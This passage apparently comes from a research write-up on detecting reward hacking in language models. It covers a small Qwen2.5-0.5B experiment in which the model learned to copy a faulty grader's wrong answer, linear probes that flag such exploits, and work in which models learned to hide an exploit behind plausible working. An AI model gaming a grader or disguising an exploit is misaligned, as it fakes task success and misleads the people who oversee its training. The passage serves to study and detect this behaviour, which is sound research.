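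The programming results are stronger evidence that reading has limits. GPT-5.3, a leading model, read worked solutions and classified 94% to 100% of the typical answers in the more honest group as genuine. With wrong hints in place of the original ones, only 55% to 59% of that group passed as genuine, so GPT-5.3 had greatly overestimated how many were honest.

### Linear probes

In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned arithmetic from a faulty grader that also accepted the answer produced by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never discovered this exploit by itself. The experimenter then printed this wrong answer in the prompt, included an example of copying it and made the sums harder. Within about five training steps, the model copied the wrong answer every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

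A probe separated exploits from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the printed value made no mistakes. Before the model began writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, close to chance.

The experimenter also tried to produce a better-hidden exploit by requiring at least four lines of working. The model solved the problems honestly instead of learning to invent working that led to the wrong value, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was a single run of a very small model, and the models trained by Wang, Joshi and colleagues did learn to hide an exploit behind working.

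Probes may still be useful during training. In the LeetCode experiment, penalizing answers that a probe flagged kept the final exploit rate at 0%, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the rate averaged 15%. The probe may have detected something that comes before the exploit, but there were only a few runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

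### Recalled or worked out

Even a correct and complete derivation doesn't show that the policy worked out the answer. Suppose a policy has attempted the divisor problem 160 times. It factors 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 and answers 24. It may be applying a general method or repeating a derivation that earned a reward earlier in training, and the text could be identical in both cases.

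Every line of the transcript is correct, so neither a closer reading nor a stronger grader can settle this. Testing the model on a matched variant, such as the question about 720, is more informative.
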